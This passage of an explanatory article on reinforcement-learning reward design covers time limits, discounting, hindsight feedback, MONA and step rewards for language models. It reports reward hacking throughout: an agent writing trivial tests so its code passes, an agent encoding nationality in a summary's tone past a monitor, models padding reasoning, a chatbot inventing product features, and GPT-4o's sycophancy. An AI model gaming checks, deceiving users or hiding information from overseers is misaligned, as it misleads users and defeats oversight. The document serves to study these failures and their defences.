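The example has two ordinary states and a goal. The expert moves from the first state to the second and then to the goal. Another policy returns from the second state to the first once before finishing. With the always-positive formula and an ideal discriminator, the reward is about 0.30 for moving to the second state, about 0.48 for moving to the goal and about 0 for moving back. At a discount factor of 0.99, the total discounted reward is 0.77 for the expert's route and 1.06 for the detour. The discriminator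 correctly gives no reward for the move back, but the detour lets the learner collect the first reward twice. The direct route would win only if the reward for the first move were less than about 2% of the reward for the last.

Kostrikov and colleagues also tried an untrained discriminator. It gave 0.5 for every action, so the reward was the same positive number at every step and contained no information about the expert. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the learner still reached about a third of the expert's score and beat a policy trained by directly copying the expert's recorded actions. An always-positive reward can thus produce fairly good results in a task where survival is useful, and a designer could mistake those results for successful imitation.

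The same formula failed completely when a simulated robot arm had to finish a task quickly, even with 600 expert demonstrations. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, a follow-up from 2020, calls the preference for long episodes survival bias and the preference for short ones termination bias. A formula that can give both positive and negative rewards can still have termination bias early in training. An untrained learner is easy to tell from an expert, so most of its rewards are negative, and Kostrikov and colleagues report that such learners commonly end the episode early instead of imitating the expert.

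Their repair replaces the final state's automatic reward of 0 with a learned one. The discriminator scores an ending based on whether the expert's episodes also end there. With this change, the arm quickly learned its tasks from human demonstrations. However, *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) points out that this doesn't handle tasks with several possible endings, only some of which mean success. Kostrikov and colleagues mark the final state with a single indicator and set everything else about it to zero, so a crash and a completed task lead to the same state. In the invented task, the goal and the pit would share one learned reward for the final state.

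### Dying, pausing and falling over

In the Atari game *Road Runner*, the player collects birdseed while a coyote gives chase. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) describes a known exploit in which the agent deliberately gets itself killed at a precise moment. It loses a life but repeats part of Level 1, where it earns more points than on Level 2.

Saunders and colleagues call the exploit a local optimum, meaning that small changes to the policy make it worse although a very different policy would be better. The exploit is partly a failure to learn, because Level 2 takes a long time to master. Suppose the replay is worth 2,000 points and a beginner would earn 300 on Level 2 in the same time. Dying earns the beginner more, even though a skilled agent could earn 5,000 on Level 2. The beginner never gains that skill because it keeps returning to Level 1. Starting some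 training episodes on Level 2 would give it the practice, much as starting episodes partway through the task did for the brick-stacking arm.

A program called playfun found a different way to avoid an ending. It uses a person's play of a Nintendo game to pick out numbers in the game's memory that tend to rise, then searches for button presses that make them rise further, without reinforcement learning. In *Tetris*, where the player has to pack falling pieces into complete rows, it stacked pieces badly and never completed a row. Just before the piece that would have ended the game, it pressed pause and left the game paused.

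Pausing *Tetris* kept the points already earned and avoided the loss. It may even have looked like slight progress, since some numbers in memory, such as the position in the music, keep rising during a pause. In *Bubble Bobble*, playfun paused for about a thousand frames on its last life until its random search found a good continuation, then resumed and killed three monsters. Pausing was reasonable there because it led to something better, but in *Tetris* it only prevented the episode from ending. A penalty for each paused frame would have made waiting forever unattractive.

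An episode can also be too short to distinguish the intended behaviour from a trick that works once. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) recounts an early attempt by Karl Sims to evolve virtual creatures that could move across land. The program bred the creatures with the highest fitness, a score that plays the role of the return. Sims measured fitness as average ground speed over a lifetime of ten simulated seconds. The creatures evolved tall, rigid bodies and moved by falling over, and some added a somersault to travel further.

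Suppose, using invented numbers, that a tall creature moves its centre 5 metres sideways by falling, while a primitive walker covers 0.2 metres per second. After 10 seconds the faller has averaged 0.5 metres per second, well ahead of the walker. The two are level at 25 seconds, and by 100 seconds the faller's average has dropped to 0.05. A longer test would have helped, but evolution could then have produced a taller creature. Sims instead let each creature settle before measuring its movement, so that a fall from the starting pose earned nothing.

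### Time limits hidden from the learner

Most training runs stop an episode after a fixed number of steps, and many learners cannot tell how many remain. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) showed in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* that this can distort learning even when the reward is otherwise sound.

Their simplest example has two states. In the first, the agent can stay for no reward or jump to the second for a reward of 1. It can't leave the second state, where it receives a reward of −1 at every later step. In a 10-step episode, jumping immediately earns 1 − 9 = −8, while jumping at the last step earns 1. An agent that can observe the current time step learns to wait until the last step and then jump. An agent that can't observe it has to treat every step alike, so the best it can do is stay and earn nothing.

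A hidden time limit also corrupts the learner's estimates. Q-learning, like many algorithms, updates its estimate for the current state using its estimate for the next one, which is called bootstrapping. When an episode ends, there is no next state, so it uses the reward alone. If time sometimes runs out in a state and sometimes doesn't, the learner receives conflicting updates for what looks like the same situation and settles on an average.

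Pardo and colleagues worked through an example of this on a grid with one goal worth 50 and another worth 20. Each move carries a penalty of 1, standing still carries none, and episodes last three steps. A square next to the larger goal has a value of 49. For squares further away, the learner includes the next square's value two thirds of the time and omits it when time runs out. Applying their formula to squares two, three and four moves away gives values of about 31, 20 and 12. But an agent four moves away cannot reach the larger goal in three steps, and should stand still to avoid the penalty for moving. The learner heads for the nearest goal anyway, because it has assigned positive values to squares from which the goal is out of reach.

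The paper proposes two repairs, depending on why the time limit exists. If the limit is part of the task, the learner should receive the remaining time as an input. On the grid, an agent trained this way goes to the nearest goal it can reach in time, and stays where it is if it can't reach any.

If the limit is only a convenience of training, the learner should treat the cut-off as if the episode had continued. The target for its estimate becomes

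$$y = \begin{cases} r & \text{if the task itself has ended} \\ r + \gamma\, \hat v(s') & \text{otherwise, including at the time limit} \end{cases}$$

where $\hat v(s')$ is the learner's estimate of what it would have earned from the last state onward. Pardo and colleagues call this partial-episode bootstrapping. The agent on the grid then heads for the goal worth 50, even from squares where the smaller goal is closer, because it no longer counts the three-step limit as an end. A shaping potential should likewise keep its usual value at such a cut-off, and drop to zero only if the cut-off is a real ending.

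The Hopper robot's behaviour depended heavily on this choice. With 300-step episodes and a visible clock, it hopped forward and then threw itself towards the finish just before time ran out. This gained distance within the limit, but the robot would have fallen if the simulation had continued. With partial-episode bootstrapping, an agent trained on episodes of only 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps, about two hours of simulated time. With neither the clock nor bootstrapping, and without discounting, the robot learned to stand still and collect at least the bonus for staying alive.

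| The designer wants | The time limit is | Suitable treatment |
|---|---|---|
| The best result in a fixed period | Part of the task | Show the learner the remaining time |
| Behaviour that continues indefinitely | A convenience of training | Estimate the rewards beyond the cut-off |
| A goal reached quickly | Usually a convenience | Charge for each step, penalise bad endings enough, and estimate beyond the cut-off |

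The estimate beyond the cut-off is only as good as the learner's experience of those later states, so Pardo and colleagues advise starting episodes from varied positions. They also note that learners without a clock often do reasonably well, for instance when episodes rarely reach the time limit or when the learner's position indicates roughly how much time has passed.

Neither repair can correct a reward that makes surviving more valuable than finishing. In the invented task with a bonus of 1 per step, an agent that can see the clock could wait for 990 steps, then walk to the goal, for a total of 1,010. If the cut-off is not treated as an ending and the discount factor is 0.99, waiting forever is worth 100 and walking straight to the goal is worth about 19.

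### Language models that run out of room

A language model in training normally ends its own episode. It writes a response as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and finishes by producing a special end token. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, notes that the policy therefore chooses the length of an episode, which also affects its training. Developers also set a maximum length and have to decide what reward a response earns if it reaches that limit without an answer.

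Scoring a cut-off response 0, like a wrong answer, is simple but penalises good reasoning that needed more tokens. In *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), a limit of about 8,000 tokens cut off roughly 40% of a mathematics model's responses at the start of training. Some of these would have reached the right answer. The model's early gains came from fitting more answers within the limit, and accuracy among completed responses began to improve only after step 100. *PAEC* (2026) reports the same adaptation, with about a tenth of responses cut off at first and far fewer later.

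It is also easy to reward a model for prolonging an episode. *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025) examines a reward that adds a response's length, as a fraction of the maximum, to its reward for being correct, so each token earns a survival bonus. By step 54 of training, the length limit was cutting off 52.9% of responses, many before they contained a complete argument. If a correct answer earns 1, a response of the maximum length also earns 1 for length alone. An attempt a quarter as long earns 0.25 plus, on average, its probability of being correct, so it must be more than 75% likely to be correct to beat a full-length response that earns nothing for correctness.

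*DAPO* (2025), a training method, addresses the problem by masking responses that reach the limit, or leaving them out of the update so that training neither rewards nor punishes them. This resembles treating the cut-off as no real ending, but unlike partial-episode bootstrapping, masking doesn't include an estimate of what would have followed. On a problem the model can't solve, rambling until the cut-off is therefore safer than answering, because a wrong answer receives a negative correction and a masked response receives none.

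That is a plausible explanation for a result in *VL Norm* (2025), where masking produced the longest responses of the methods compared on a number puzzle. The paper itself suggests that overlong responses grew because they carried no penalty. DAPO's alternative, which penalizes responses by how far they overrun, produced the shortest responses and limited exploration and performance. Neither fix helped in this test, although it used only one puzzle and a small model.

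The right way to treat cut-off responses seems to depend on how tight the token limit is. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) trained models in stages with increasing limits and found that masking these responses helped when the limit was short. The benefit shrank at 16,000 tokens and nearly vanished at 24,000. At 32,000, counting them as failures worked better, and the resulting model also wrote more concisely. A short limit interrupts many responses that were on their way to a correct answer. A response still unfinished at a long limit is less likely to have been on its way to one, so penalizing it is less often a mistake.

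Coding agents face the same choice over longer tasks. Together AI trained DeepSWE, an agent that repairs software, with a reward of 1 if its submitted repair passed a selection of tests. The agent ended the episode by submitting. According to rLLM's *DeepSWE* documentation, training masked runs that exceeded the length limit or ran out of time. An agent that finds the right repair but keeps checking it until the run hits a limit therefore gets no reward, and the run doesn't teach it to submit sooner.

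Agents may also face a different limit in use than in training. *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026) allowed 60 turns per task in training, to save computation, and 150 in evaluation, to leave room for checking and submitting. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) found that as the number of allowed turns fell, the advantage of reinforcement-trained agents over the untrained models narrowed, and in some cases vanished or reversed. The pattern appeared in several model families and in tasks ranging from a small grid game to work in a computer terminal. A policy that makes good use of many turns may spend the early ones on steps that help only later.

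*Lost in Context* (2026) found that reasoning models sometimes declare a problem too long to solve when they could have solved it, and attributed this partly to poor estimates of the tokens required. Models that gave up overestimated the number by about 24%, while those that went ahead underestimated it by 19%. The paper doesn't trace the behaviour to how training ended episodes.

A model can also misjudge how much time it has left. *The model that learned to worry*, a secondhand account by fischerafael, reports that the software company Cognition saw Claude Sonnet 4.5 take shortcuts and finish tasks too early as it approached what it took to be the end of its context window. It consistently underestimated how many tokens remained. Cognition's fix included switching to a version with a million-token window. Pardo and colleagues recommend showing a learner the remaining time, but this helps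 only if the learner reads the figure correctly and can judge how much of that time the task will take.

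## How far ahead the reward counts

A learner that gives little weight to distant rewards will accept serious harm later for a small gain now, while one that gives them full weight may find long plans that score well for reasons nobody intended. The discount factor, γ, controls this weight most directly. A reward of 1 at every step forever is worth 1 + γ + γ² + …, or 1/(1 − γ). Researchers therefore often treat 1/(1 − γ) as the learner's horizon, which is about 100 steps when γ is 0.99 and 1,000 steps when it is 0.999.

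### Harm beyond the horizon

Suppose a shortcut earns a reward of 1 now and causes a harm of 10 after 500 steps. At a discount factor of 0.99, the harm counts for 10 × 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.07, so the shortcut is worth taking. At 0.999, the harm counts for about 6, so the shortcut is a clear loss. The shortcut breaks even at a discount factor of about 0.9954. The reward function includes the full harm in both cases, but at 0.99 the learner has almost no reason to avoid it.

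Knox gives an example in which an agent chooses between two loops, each two steps long, and chooses again after every lap. One loop gives a reward of 1 and then 0, while the other gives 0 and then 2. With a discount factor of γ, a lap is worth 1 on the first loop and 2γ on the second, so the agent chooses the first loop whenever γ is below 0.5, even though it gives half as much reward per lap.

Knox recommends converting the discount factor into time. Programs for self-driving cars often act every 100 milliseconds, which gives these figures:

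| Discount factor | A reward falls to 10% of its value after | It falls to 1% after |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.2 seconds | 4.4 seconds |
| 0.99 | 23 seconds | 46 seconds |
| 0.999 | 3.8 minutes | 7.7 minutes |

At 0.99, which sounds patient, a car's learner would nearly ignore anything a minute away.

Knox warns against confusing two discount factors. The task's discount factor defines which behaviour is best, while the learning algorithm's is a setting that designers lower to keep training stable. Knox hasn't seen the algorithm's discount factor set above 0.999 in papers on deep reinforcement learning, and it is usually 0.99 or less. A designer can therefore define the task without discounting and still train a policy that takes the shortcut. The shortcut's undiscounted rewards total −9, which exposes the problem.

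For tasks that end, Knox advises leaving the task itself undiscounted, because people don't judge outcomes by exponential discounting and because an undiscounted total is easier to interpret. Tasks that never end usually need discounting to keep the total finite. But with a discount factor of 0.99, the first 500 steps carry more than 99% of the weight. If the policy is too simple to act well everywhere, training it to maximize discounted reward from the starting state may sacrifice performance in the situations where the agent will spend most of its time.

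Raising the discount factor can destabilise training and make looping endlessly for bonuses more valuable than reaching the goal.

### Ratings given before the consequences

Developers train chatbots partly on human feedback. People compare or rate responses, a reward model learns to predict their judgements, and reinforcement learning trains the chatbot to raise the predicted score. Raters usually judge a response as soon as they have read it. Harm from bad advice comes after the rating, so the reward does not include it. Changing the discount factor cannot correct this, because there is no later penalty to weight.

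*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) argues that feedback collected during a conversation trains models for immediate approval, and that judgements should be collected over time. *Position* (2026) argues that such feedback favours agreement and validation over useful discomfort. It cites a widely reported case in which a user's late-night chat grew over several days into an all-consuming story, while the user slept and ate badly. Rating any single reply could have missed that decline.

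In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days after completing the release. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it tried to please users at the expense of honesty or their interests. It validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In a shorter note on the withdrawal, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

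OpenAI also tested the update on a small number of users before release, and they seemed to like it. Such tests measured thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so they had much of the same weakness as the reward. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead because the users had responded well.

This is good evidence that immediate approval can mislead both training and testing, but weaker evidence about the thumbs-up data alone. OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used memories of earlier conversations, and called its explanation an early assessment. It also found the ratings generally useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

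### Judging with hindsight

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of early ratings under controlled conditions. A chatbot advised a shopper who had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. The shopper could choose one of three products or buy nothing. The chatbot had more product details than the shopper, but some were missing, and it could make those up.

Liang and colleagues trained one version of the chatbot on judgements made straight after the conversation. For another, they simulated the purchase and revealed whether the product met the requirement before asking for a judgement. They call the second method reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, or RLHS. A larger language model played the shopper and the judge during training.

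They measured satisfaction on a five-point scale and defined the real benefit, which they call true utility, separately:

- Buying nothing scores 0.
- Buying a product that fails the requirement scores −1.
- Buying a suitable product scores the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid.

If the cheapest suitable television costs $1,000 and the shopper pays $1,250 for another suitable one, the score is 0.8.

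One chatbot model trained on immediate feedback scored 0.97 for simulated satisfaction (rescaled to run from −1 to 1) but −0.71 for true utility. It had learned to claim that products had features they lacked. Training on hindsight feedback raised true utility to 0.18 and lowered satisfaction to 0.41.

Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of a different chatbot model on 200 people, with half using each version. Participants rated the chatbot after deciding what to buy, and again after buyers had learned whether their product was suitable.

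| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings of the two chatbots were almost identical, so a company that collected only those would have had no reason to prefer the better one. People advised by the worse chatbot did worse on average than if they had bought nothing.

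Hindsight helps because the judge no longer has to predict the outcome. A chatbot can make the judge's prediction more favorable by exaggerating, but exaggerating doesn't change whether the television has 8K resolution. The simulator doesn't have to be very accurate, as long as the chatbot's claims can't influence its results. Liang and colleagues got a true utility of 0.12 even when the small chatbot model simulated the outcomes itself.

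They also worked out how much hindsight is enough. If the judge learns the outcomes of the first $N$ steps after the conversation, cutting off the rest changes the comparison between two policies by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max}-r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}$$

where $r_{\max}$ and $r_{\min}$ are the largest and smallest possible rewards per step. For rewards between 0 and 1 and 500 steps of hindsight, the limit is about 0.65 at a discount factor of 0.99, out of a possible total of 100. At 0.999, it is about 606 out of 1,000. Someone who cares about distant consequences therefore needs much longer hindsight.

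A television's resolution is an easy case because the outcome depends on a single fact. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer chains of cause and effect would need a more elaborate simulation. They also involved real people only in evaluation, not training.

After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI planned to give more weight to long-term user satisfaction. That would penalise advice that people later regret, but it would also reward the model for influencing how they feel later. If training rewarded satisfaction over many conversations, it could favour a model that gradually made users more dependent or easier to please.

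### One step at a time

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) distinguish a single undesired action that earns a high reward from multi-step reward hacking, which takes at least two steps, none of which would earn the reward alone. Longer plans give an agent more ways to interfere with its own evaluation and can take it into situations that its overseer (the person or system that supplies the reward) doesn't understand.

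MONA stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. It works as follows:

1. The agent takes one step, such as writing a set of software tests.
2. The overseer rates how useful that step seems for the rest of the task, without observing what it leads to.
3. Training adds this approval to any immediate reward and makes the step more or less likely on the basis of that sum alone.
4. The agent takes the next step, and the process repeats. Later rewards never change the credit for earlier steps.

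In symbols, MONA keeps the immediate reward $r$ for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, and replaces all the later rewards in the return with the overseer's approval, $r^A$:

$$r(s_t,a_t)+r^A(s_t,a_t)$$

MONA in effect sets the discount factor to zero and uses a reward that accounts for later consequences. Potential-based shaping would preserve any loophole in the original reward, whereas MONA is designed to change which policy is best, so that a long plan is rewarded only if each step looks good to the overseer.

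Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three tasks. In one, Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to solve it. Another copy of the model rated the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how thoroughly they covered the problem. The model earned reward when its code passed the tests it had written.

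After about 500 training updates, the ordinary agent was writing trivial tests. When asked for code to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list already in order, then wrote code that returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent earned less measured reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests.

The experiment gave the test-writing reward a tenth of the weight of the code reward. Suppose, for illustration, that thorough tests earn 0.10 and lead to code that passes 70% of them, while trivial tests earn 0.08 and lead to code that passes them all. Over both steps, thorough tests earn 0.80 (0.10 + 0.70) and trivial tests earn 1.08 (0.08 + 1.00), so ordinary training favours the trivial tests. MONA compares only the first-step rewards, 0.10 and 0.08, so it favours the thorough tests.

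In another task, the agent summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan using only the summary. Farquhar and colleagues constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, while the applicant's finances predicted it 70% of the time. The reward was 1 for a right decision and −1 for a wrong one, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

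The ordinary agent scored above 0.4 by hiding nationality in the tone of its summaries. It described the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. A monitor that penalised references to nationality almost never caught this. The MONA agent scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality on an application didn't affect its decisions. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality, yet the ordinary agent still hid it. They suspect the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training.

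In the remaining task, Camera Dropbox, an agent on a small grid earns 1 for each box it pushes into a hole, although the designer wants only one box there. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, so an agent that blocks the camera can score twice. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, checked the published result against the data Farquhar and colleagues released. After ordinary training, the agent exploited the camera in 91.5% of episodes. After training with MONA, it did so in 0.0% and completed the intended task in 99.9%. Heath reran a simpler version of the experiment but not the full neural-network training, so this isn't yet an independent replication of those percentages.

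### The price of a short horizon

MONA limits an agent to plans whose steps an overseer can see the value of in advance, so a move like AlphaGo's Move 37 would have been difficult or impossible to learn this way. With perfect approval, MONA finds the best policy. If approval is based on how well an expert would be expected to do after each action, MONA does at least as well as that expert. If the approval is poor, the agent may be unable to do the task. Farquhar and colleagues intend MONA for systems strong enough that people can't evaluate their plans. They don't recommend it for the systems of 2025, since developers could still detect and correct most reward hacking.

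Intermediate horizons are also possible. In Camera Dropbox, Farquhar and colleagues varied how many steps of future reward the agent considered. When the approval was noisy, very short horizons often led to failure, moderate ones to the intended behaviour, and long ones to blocking the camera. When blocking the camera required moving more boxes, a longer horizon remained safe. A real designer wouldn't know the length of the shortest harmful plan, so they would have to guess low.

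A fixed cut-off limits planning more firmly than a discount factor does. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward of 10,000 that arrives 500 steps later still counts for about 66, which may be enough to justify a long and harmful plan. But even with a cut-off, an agent can carry out the first half of a harmful plan without planning the rest, because that half happens to look good by itself.

MONA also does not prevent harmful actions that need only one step. In the programming task, the agent could write code that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. Sycophancy is another example, because one flattering reply can earn immediate approval. Training on ratings of single replies already has a short horizon, so MONA would not have prevented the problem with GPT-4o.

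Filan (2025) questions the programming result in *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, an interview with one of MONA's developers. If trivial tests are correct, a rater that checks only correctness should score them as highly as thorough ones. Both would then earn 0.10 in the calculation above, and training with MONA would not favour either. Lindner replied that the rater probably scored thorough tests slightly higher despite its instructions, as a person might. The team hadn't tested a reward for correctness alone. MONA removes the incentive to prepare a hack, but the rater still has to score better work higher for the agent to have a reason to improve.

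Filan also raises an objection that Richard Ngo made in 2020. An overseer who approves a step has to predict where it will lead, and may get this wrong. Someone might approve the opening paragraph of a book because the book seems likely to sell, without realising that the finished book will be propaganda. Short-sighted training would then reinforce the start of a harmful long-term plan. Farquhar and colleagues accept part of this objection, since their analysis finds that a MONA agent still has an incentive to manipulate the approval for its current step.

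### Delayed judgement and short-sighted training

Liang and colleagues want judges to learn the outcome before giving feedback, while Farquhar and colleagues want approval not to depend on the outcome. They disagree more about what the judge should know than about how far ahead the agent plans. In Liang and colleagues' setting, the chatbot takes no action after the shopper decides, so it has no later step in which to complete a plan.

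Farquhar and colleagues tested a form of hindsight in the loan task. A fixed copy of the model read each summary and made the loan decision, and they used the result as the approval for the summary. The agent soon learned to convey nationality through tone again, and the fixed model responded to it. Hindsight had helped the shoppers because the outcome being judged was whether they got a suitable television, which was what they wanted. In the loan task, the reward favoured decisions based on nationality, so judging the result more accurately still meant rewarding the wrong thing.

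Hindsight therefore works better when people can recognise a bad result but can't easily predict it, and the agent can't tamper with the evidence. MONA works better when a bad result may look good, or when the agent can influence how others measure it, provided the overseer can judge individual steps. If the overseer can judge neither the steps nor the results, neither method is enough. Farquhar and colleagues prefer foresight for future systems that exceed human abilities, combined with other methods to catch single harmful steps.

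One way to combine the two approaches is to use the outcomes of past attempts to train an overseer that approves new steps without waiting for their results. Heath's experiments come closest to this. One classifier estimated whether a step was part of the intended behaviour, another estimated whether it was part of a hack, and the difference between their estimates served as the approval. In the best run, the agent never exploited the camera, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time.

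Heath cautions that an agent that fails at almost everything has little opportunity to cheat. The runs lasted at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and most used a single random seed. The combination also requires someone to identify the hacks in past attempts, whereas MONA is attractive mainly because it can work when nobody can identify them.

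## Rewarding steps or results in language models

A language model usually writes out its reasoning before answering a mathematics problem. Developers can reward the answer, the reasoning or both. An outcome reward depends only on the final result, for example 1 if the answer matches the known solution and 0 if it doesn't. A process reward scores each step of the reasoning separately, typically a line or a short paragraph at a time.

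A simple program can check an answer against a known solution but can't judge the reasoning behind it, so developers train a second model, called a process reward model, to score each step. Some train it on steps that people have marked right or wrong. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, generated the labels automatically. They had a language model finish the solution eight times from each step, and labelled the step correct if any attempt reached the right answer. This test is lenient, because a step passes 83% of the time even if each attempt has only a 20% chance of success. A step that adds nothing also passes if the model can still solve the problem afterwards.

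### The dispute over step rewards

Suppose a model simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes and writes 1/4. The answer is right, so the model receives the full outcome reward, and training makes it use the bad method more often. A process reward could give no credit for the crossing-out, which is the main argument for rewarding steps. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) describes a common belief that process rewards give a model fewer opportunities for reward hacking.

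The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, from June 2026, makes the opposing argument that every added reward is another thing to exploit, and that sparse rewards are harder to hack because they offer "fewer degrees of freedom". A step reward may also teach a model to imitate careful reasoning, with the right transition words and logical markers, without reasoning carefully. But the survey accepts that sparse rewards can leave a model right for the wrong reasons, and it recommends developing extra rewards alongside protections against hacking.

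Outcome rewards and step rewards can both fail. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), another survey, lists right answers reached by wrong logic, which still earn an outcome reward. It also lists reasoning that never reaches a solution, solutions with too few steps, and meaningless repetition. All three have occurred in experiments with step rewards.

Outcome rewards and step rewards usually differ in source as well as timing. An outcome reward comes from comparing the model's answer with a known answer, while a step reward comes from a learned scorer that makes mistakes. A failure under step rewards could therefore be due to the number of rewards, the learned scorer, or both.

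### Adding up step scores

Adding up step scores can favour filler over sound steps, although it fits reinforcement learning, which maximises a sum of rewards. Suppose one solution has three sound steps that score 0.6 each, and another has twenty filler steps that score 0.3 each. The filler solution gets the higher total, 6.0 against 1.8, even though each of its steps scores lower. A positive score for each step works like a survival bonus because every extra step raises the total.

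Gao and colleagues encountered this problem with Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small model from 2024. A right answer earned 5 and each step earned up to 1, so six steps scoring about 0.95 each earned more than a right answer. In one example, the task was to find the tenth term of a number sequence. The trained model wrote steps such as "Understand pattern" and "Solve", which scored 0.98 and 0.93. Later steps were just a single word or an emoji and scored only 0.12 to 0.20, but they still added to the total, which reached 146.42.

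The table gives the model's accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems.

| Reward used in training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 24.90% |
| Right answer only | 30.58% |
| Right answer and a learned score for the whole solution | 30.57% |
| Right answer and summed step scores | 11.16% |
| Right answer and clipped step scores | 30.30% |
| Right answer and differenced step scores | 30.68% |
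| Right answer and step scores both clipped and differenced | 31.44% |

The figure for summed step scores comes from the first of five passes through the training data, because accuracy fell after that. A learned model also scored the whole solution, but the policy received that score only once per solution, and it did no harm. This suggests that repeated rewards within a solution caused the collapse, and not just the use of a learned scorer. Rescaling the step scores to a standard average and spread only delayed the collapse. Accuracy was 29.66% after two passes and 12.36% after five.

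Gao and colleagues proposed two repairs. Clipping subtracts a threshold η from each score and sets anything above zero to zero:

$$\min(\text{score} - \eta,\ 0)$$

With a threshold of 0.5, each filler step in the example lowers the reward by 0.2, for a total of −4, while the sound steps don't change it. Extra steps can no longer raise the reward, but the threshold has to be set correctly. At 0.7, each sound step would lower the reward by 0.1, and the model would get a higher reward by writing fewer of them.

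Differencing gives each step a reward equal to its own score minus the score of the next step. The exceptions are the last step, which earns no step reward, and the one before it, which earns its full score. The rewards therefore add up to the score of the first step, which is 0.3 for the filler and 0.6 for the sound solution. Potential-based shaping cancels in a similar way, but its remaining term depends on the starting state, which the learner can't choose. With differencing, the model writes the first step, so it can still gain from an opening that scores well.

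Differencing also changes how training assigns credit. The total reward from any step onward is that step's own score plus the reward for the answer. As in MONA, the scores of later steps never increase the credit for earlier ones, but with differencing the reward for the answer still does.

The repairs prevented the collapse, but the best combination gained less than one percentage point over rewarding the answer alone. Gao and colleagues found similarly small improvements on nearly every measure across six models, all with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters.

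### Counting only the worst step

When developers use a process reward model to choose among finished solutions, they usually judge each by its lowest-scoring step, since one wrong step can ruin a proof. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) applied the same rule to training. Under this rule, the filler solution scores 0.3 and the sound one 0.6, and adding steps can't raise either score.

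They implemented this by reweighting the scores so that an ordinary sum comes close to the minimum. If step $i$ has score $r_i$, it earns

$$r_i^{*} = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\; r_i$$

where a small value of $T$ puts almost all the weight on the worst step. Cheng and colleagues used 0.1. Three steps at 0.6 and one at 0.1 then add up to about 0.11.

With summed scores, training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed at update 25. By update 80, its average over five mathematics tests had fallen to around 30, from 39.5 before training. One example shows how this happens. The scorer gave high marks to the opening steps, which planned the solution, and low marks to mistakes in the calculations that followed. Summing made planning more likely and calculating less likely, so the model learned to plan without solving anything. Under the minimum rule, the same scores made every step of the failed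 solution less likely, especially the first mistake.

With the minimum rule, training stayed stable for more than 200 updates and reached a given accuracy in about 30% of the updates that an outcome reward needed. The evidence for better final accuracy is weaker. The paper reports averages of 49.3 for step rewards alone and 48.3 for outcome rewards alone, but the five test scores behind the 49.3 figure also average 48.3. Using step rewards throughout and checking the answers on a tenth of the problems raised the average to 53.3. Most of that gain came from one contest of 40 problems, where the combination scored 82.5% and each reward alone scored 60%. On the other four tests, the combination led by about 0.6 points on average. It also scored highest on two other models, by 2.0 and 2.7 points.

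The minimum rule also has a loophole. At about update 270, the model trained on step rewards alone began earning more reward while answering far fewer questions correctly. It had learned to reply with "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday.", or nothing. The process reward model reads from left to right, so it scores each step without information about later ones, and a polite phrase contains no mistake. Additional steps can lower the minimum but never raise it, so a ten-step proof whose weakest step scores 0.6 earns less than a single polite phrase that scores 0.9. Cheng and colleagues observed these empty or irrelevant replies in every experiment that used step rewards alone.

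Checking some of the answers helps because "Thank you." never matches a solution. But a run that combined answer checking with step rewards, and doubled the weight of the step rewards, also failed. At update 361, the model began producing long, repetitive responses that the answer checker accepted, and training collapsed within five updates. Cheng and colleagues tried giving such responses no reward, but the model learned to repeat itself in ways their detector missed. The process reward model could in principle have penalized the repetition, but its training data contained no examples of it.

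Another way to combine the rewards is to make one depend on the other. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, describes a method for training coding models that rewards the reasoning only if the resulting code runs correctly. A model would then earn nothing from a polite phrase alone, but it could still pad a correct solution with extra steps if the step scores were added up.

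### Rewarding a rise in the chance of success

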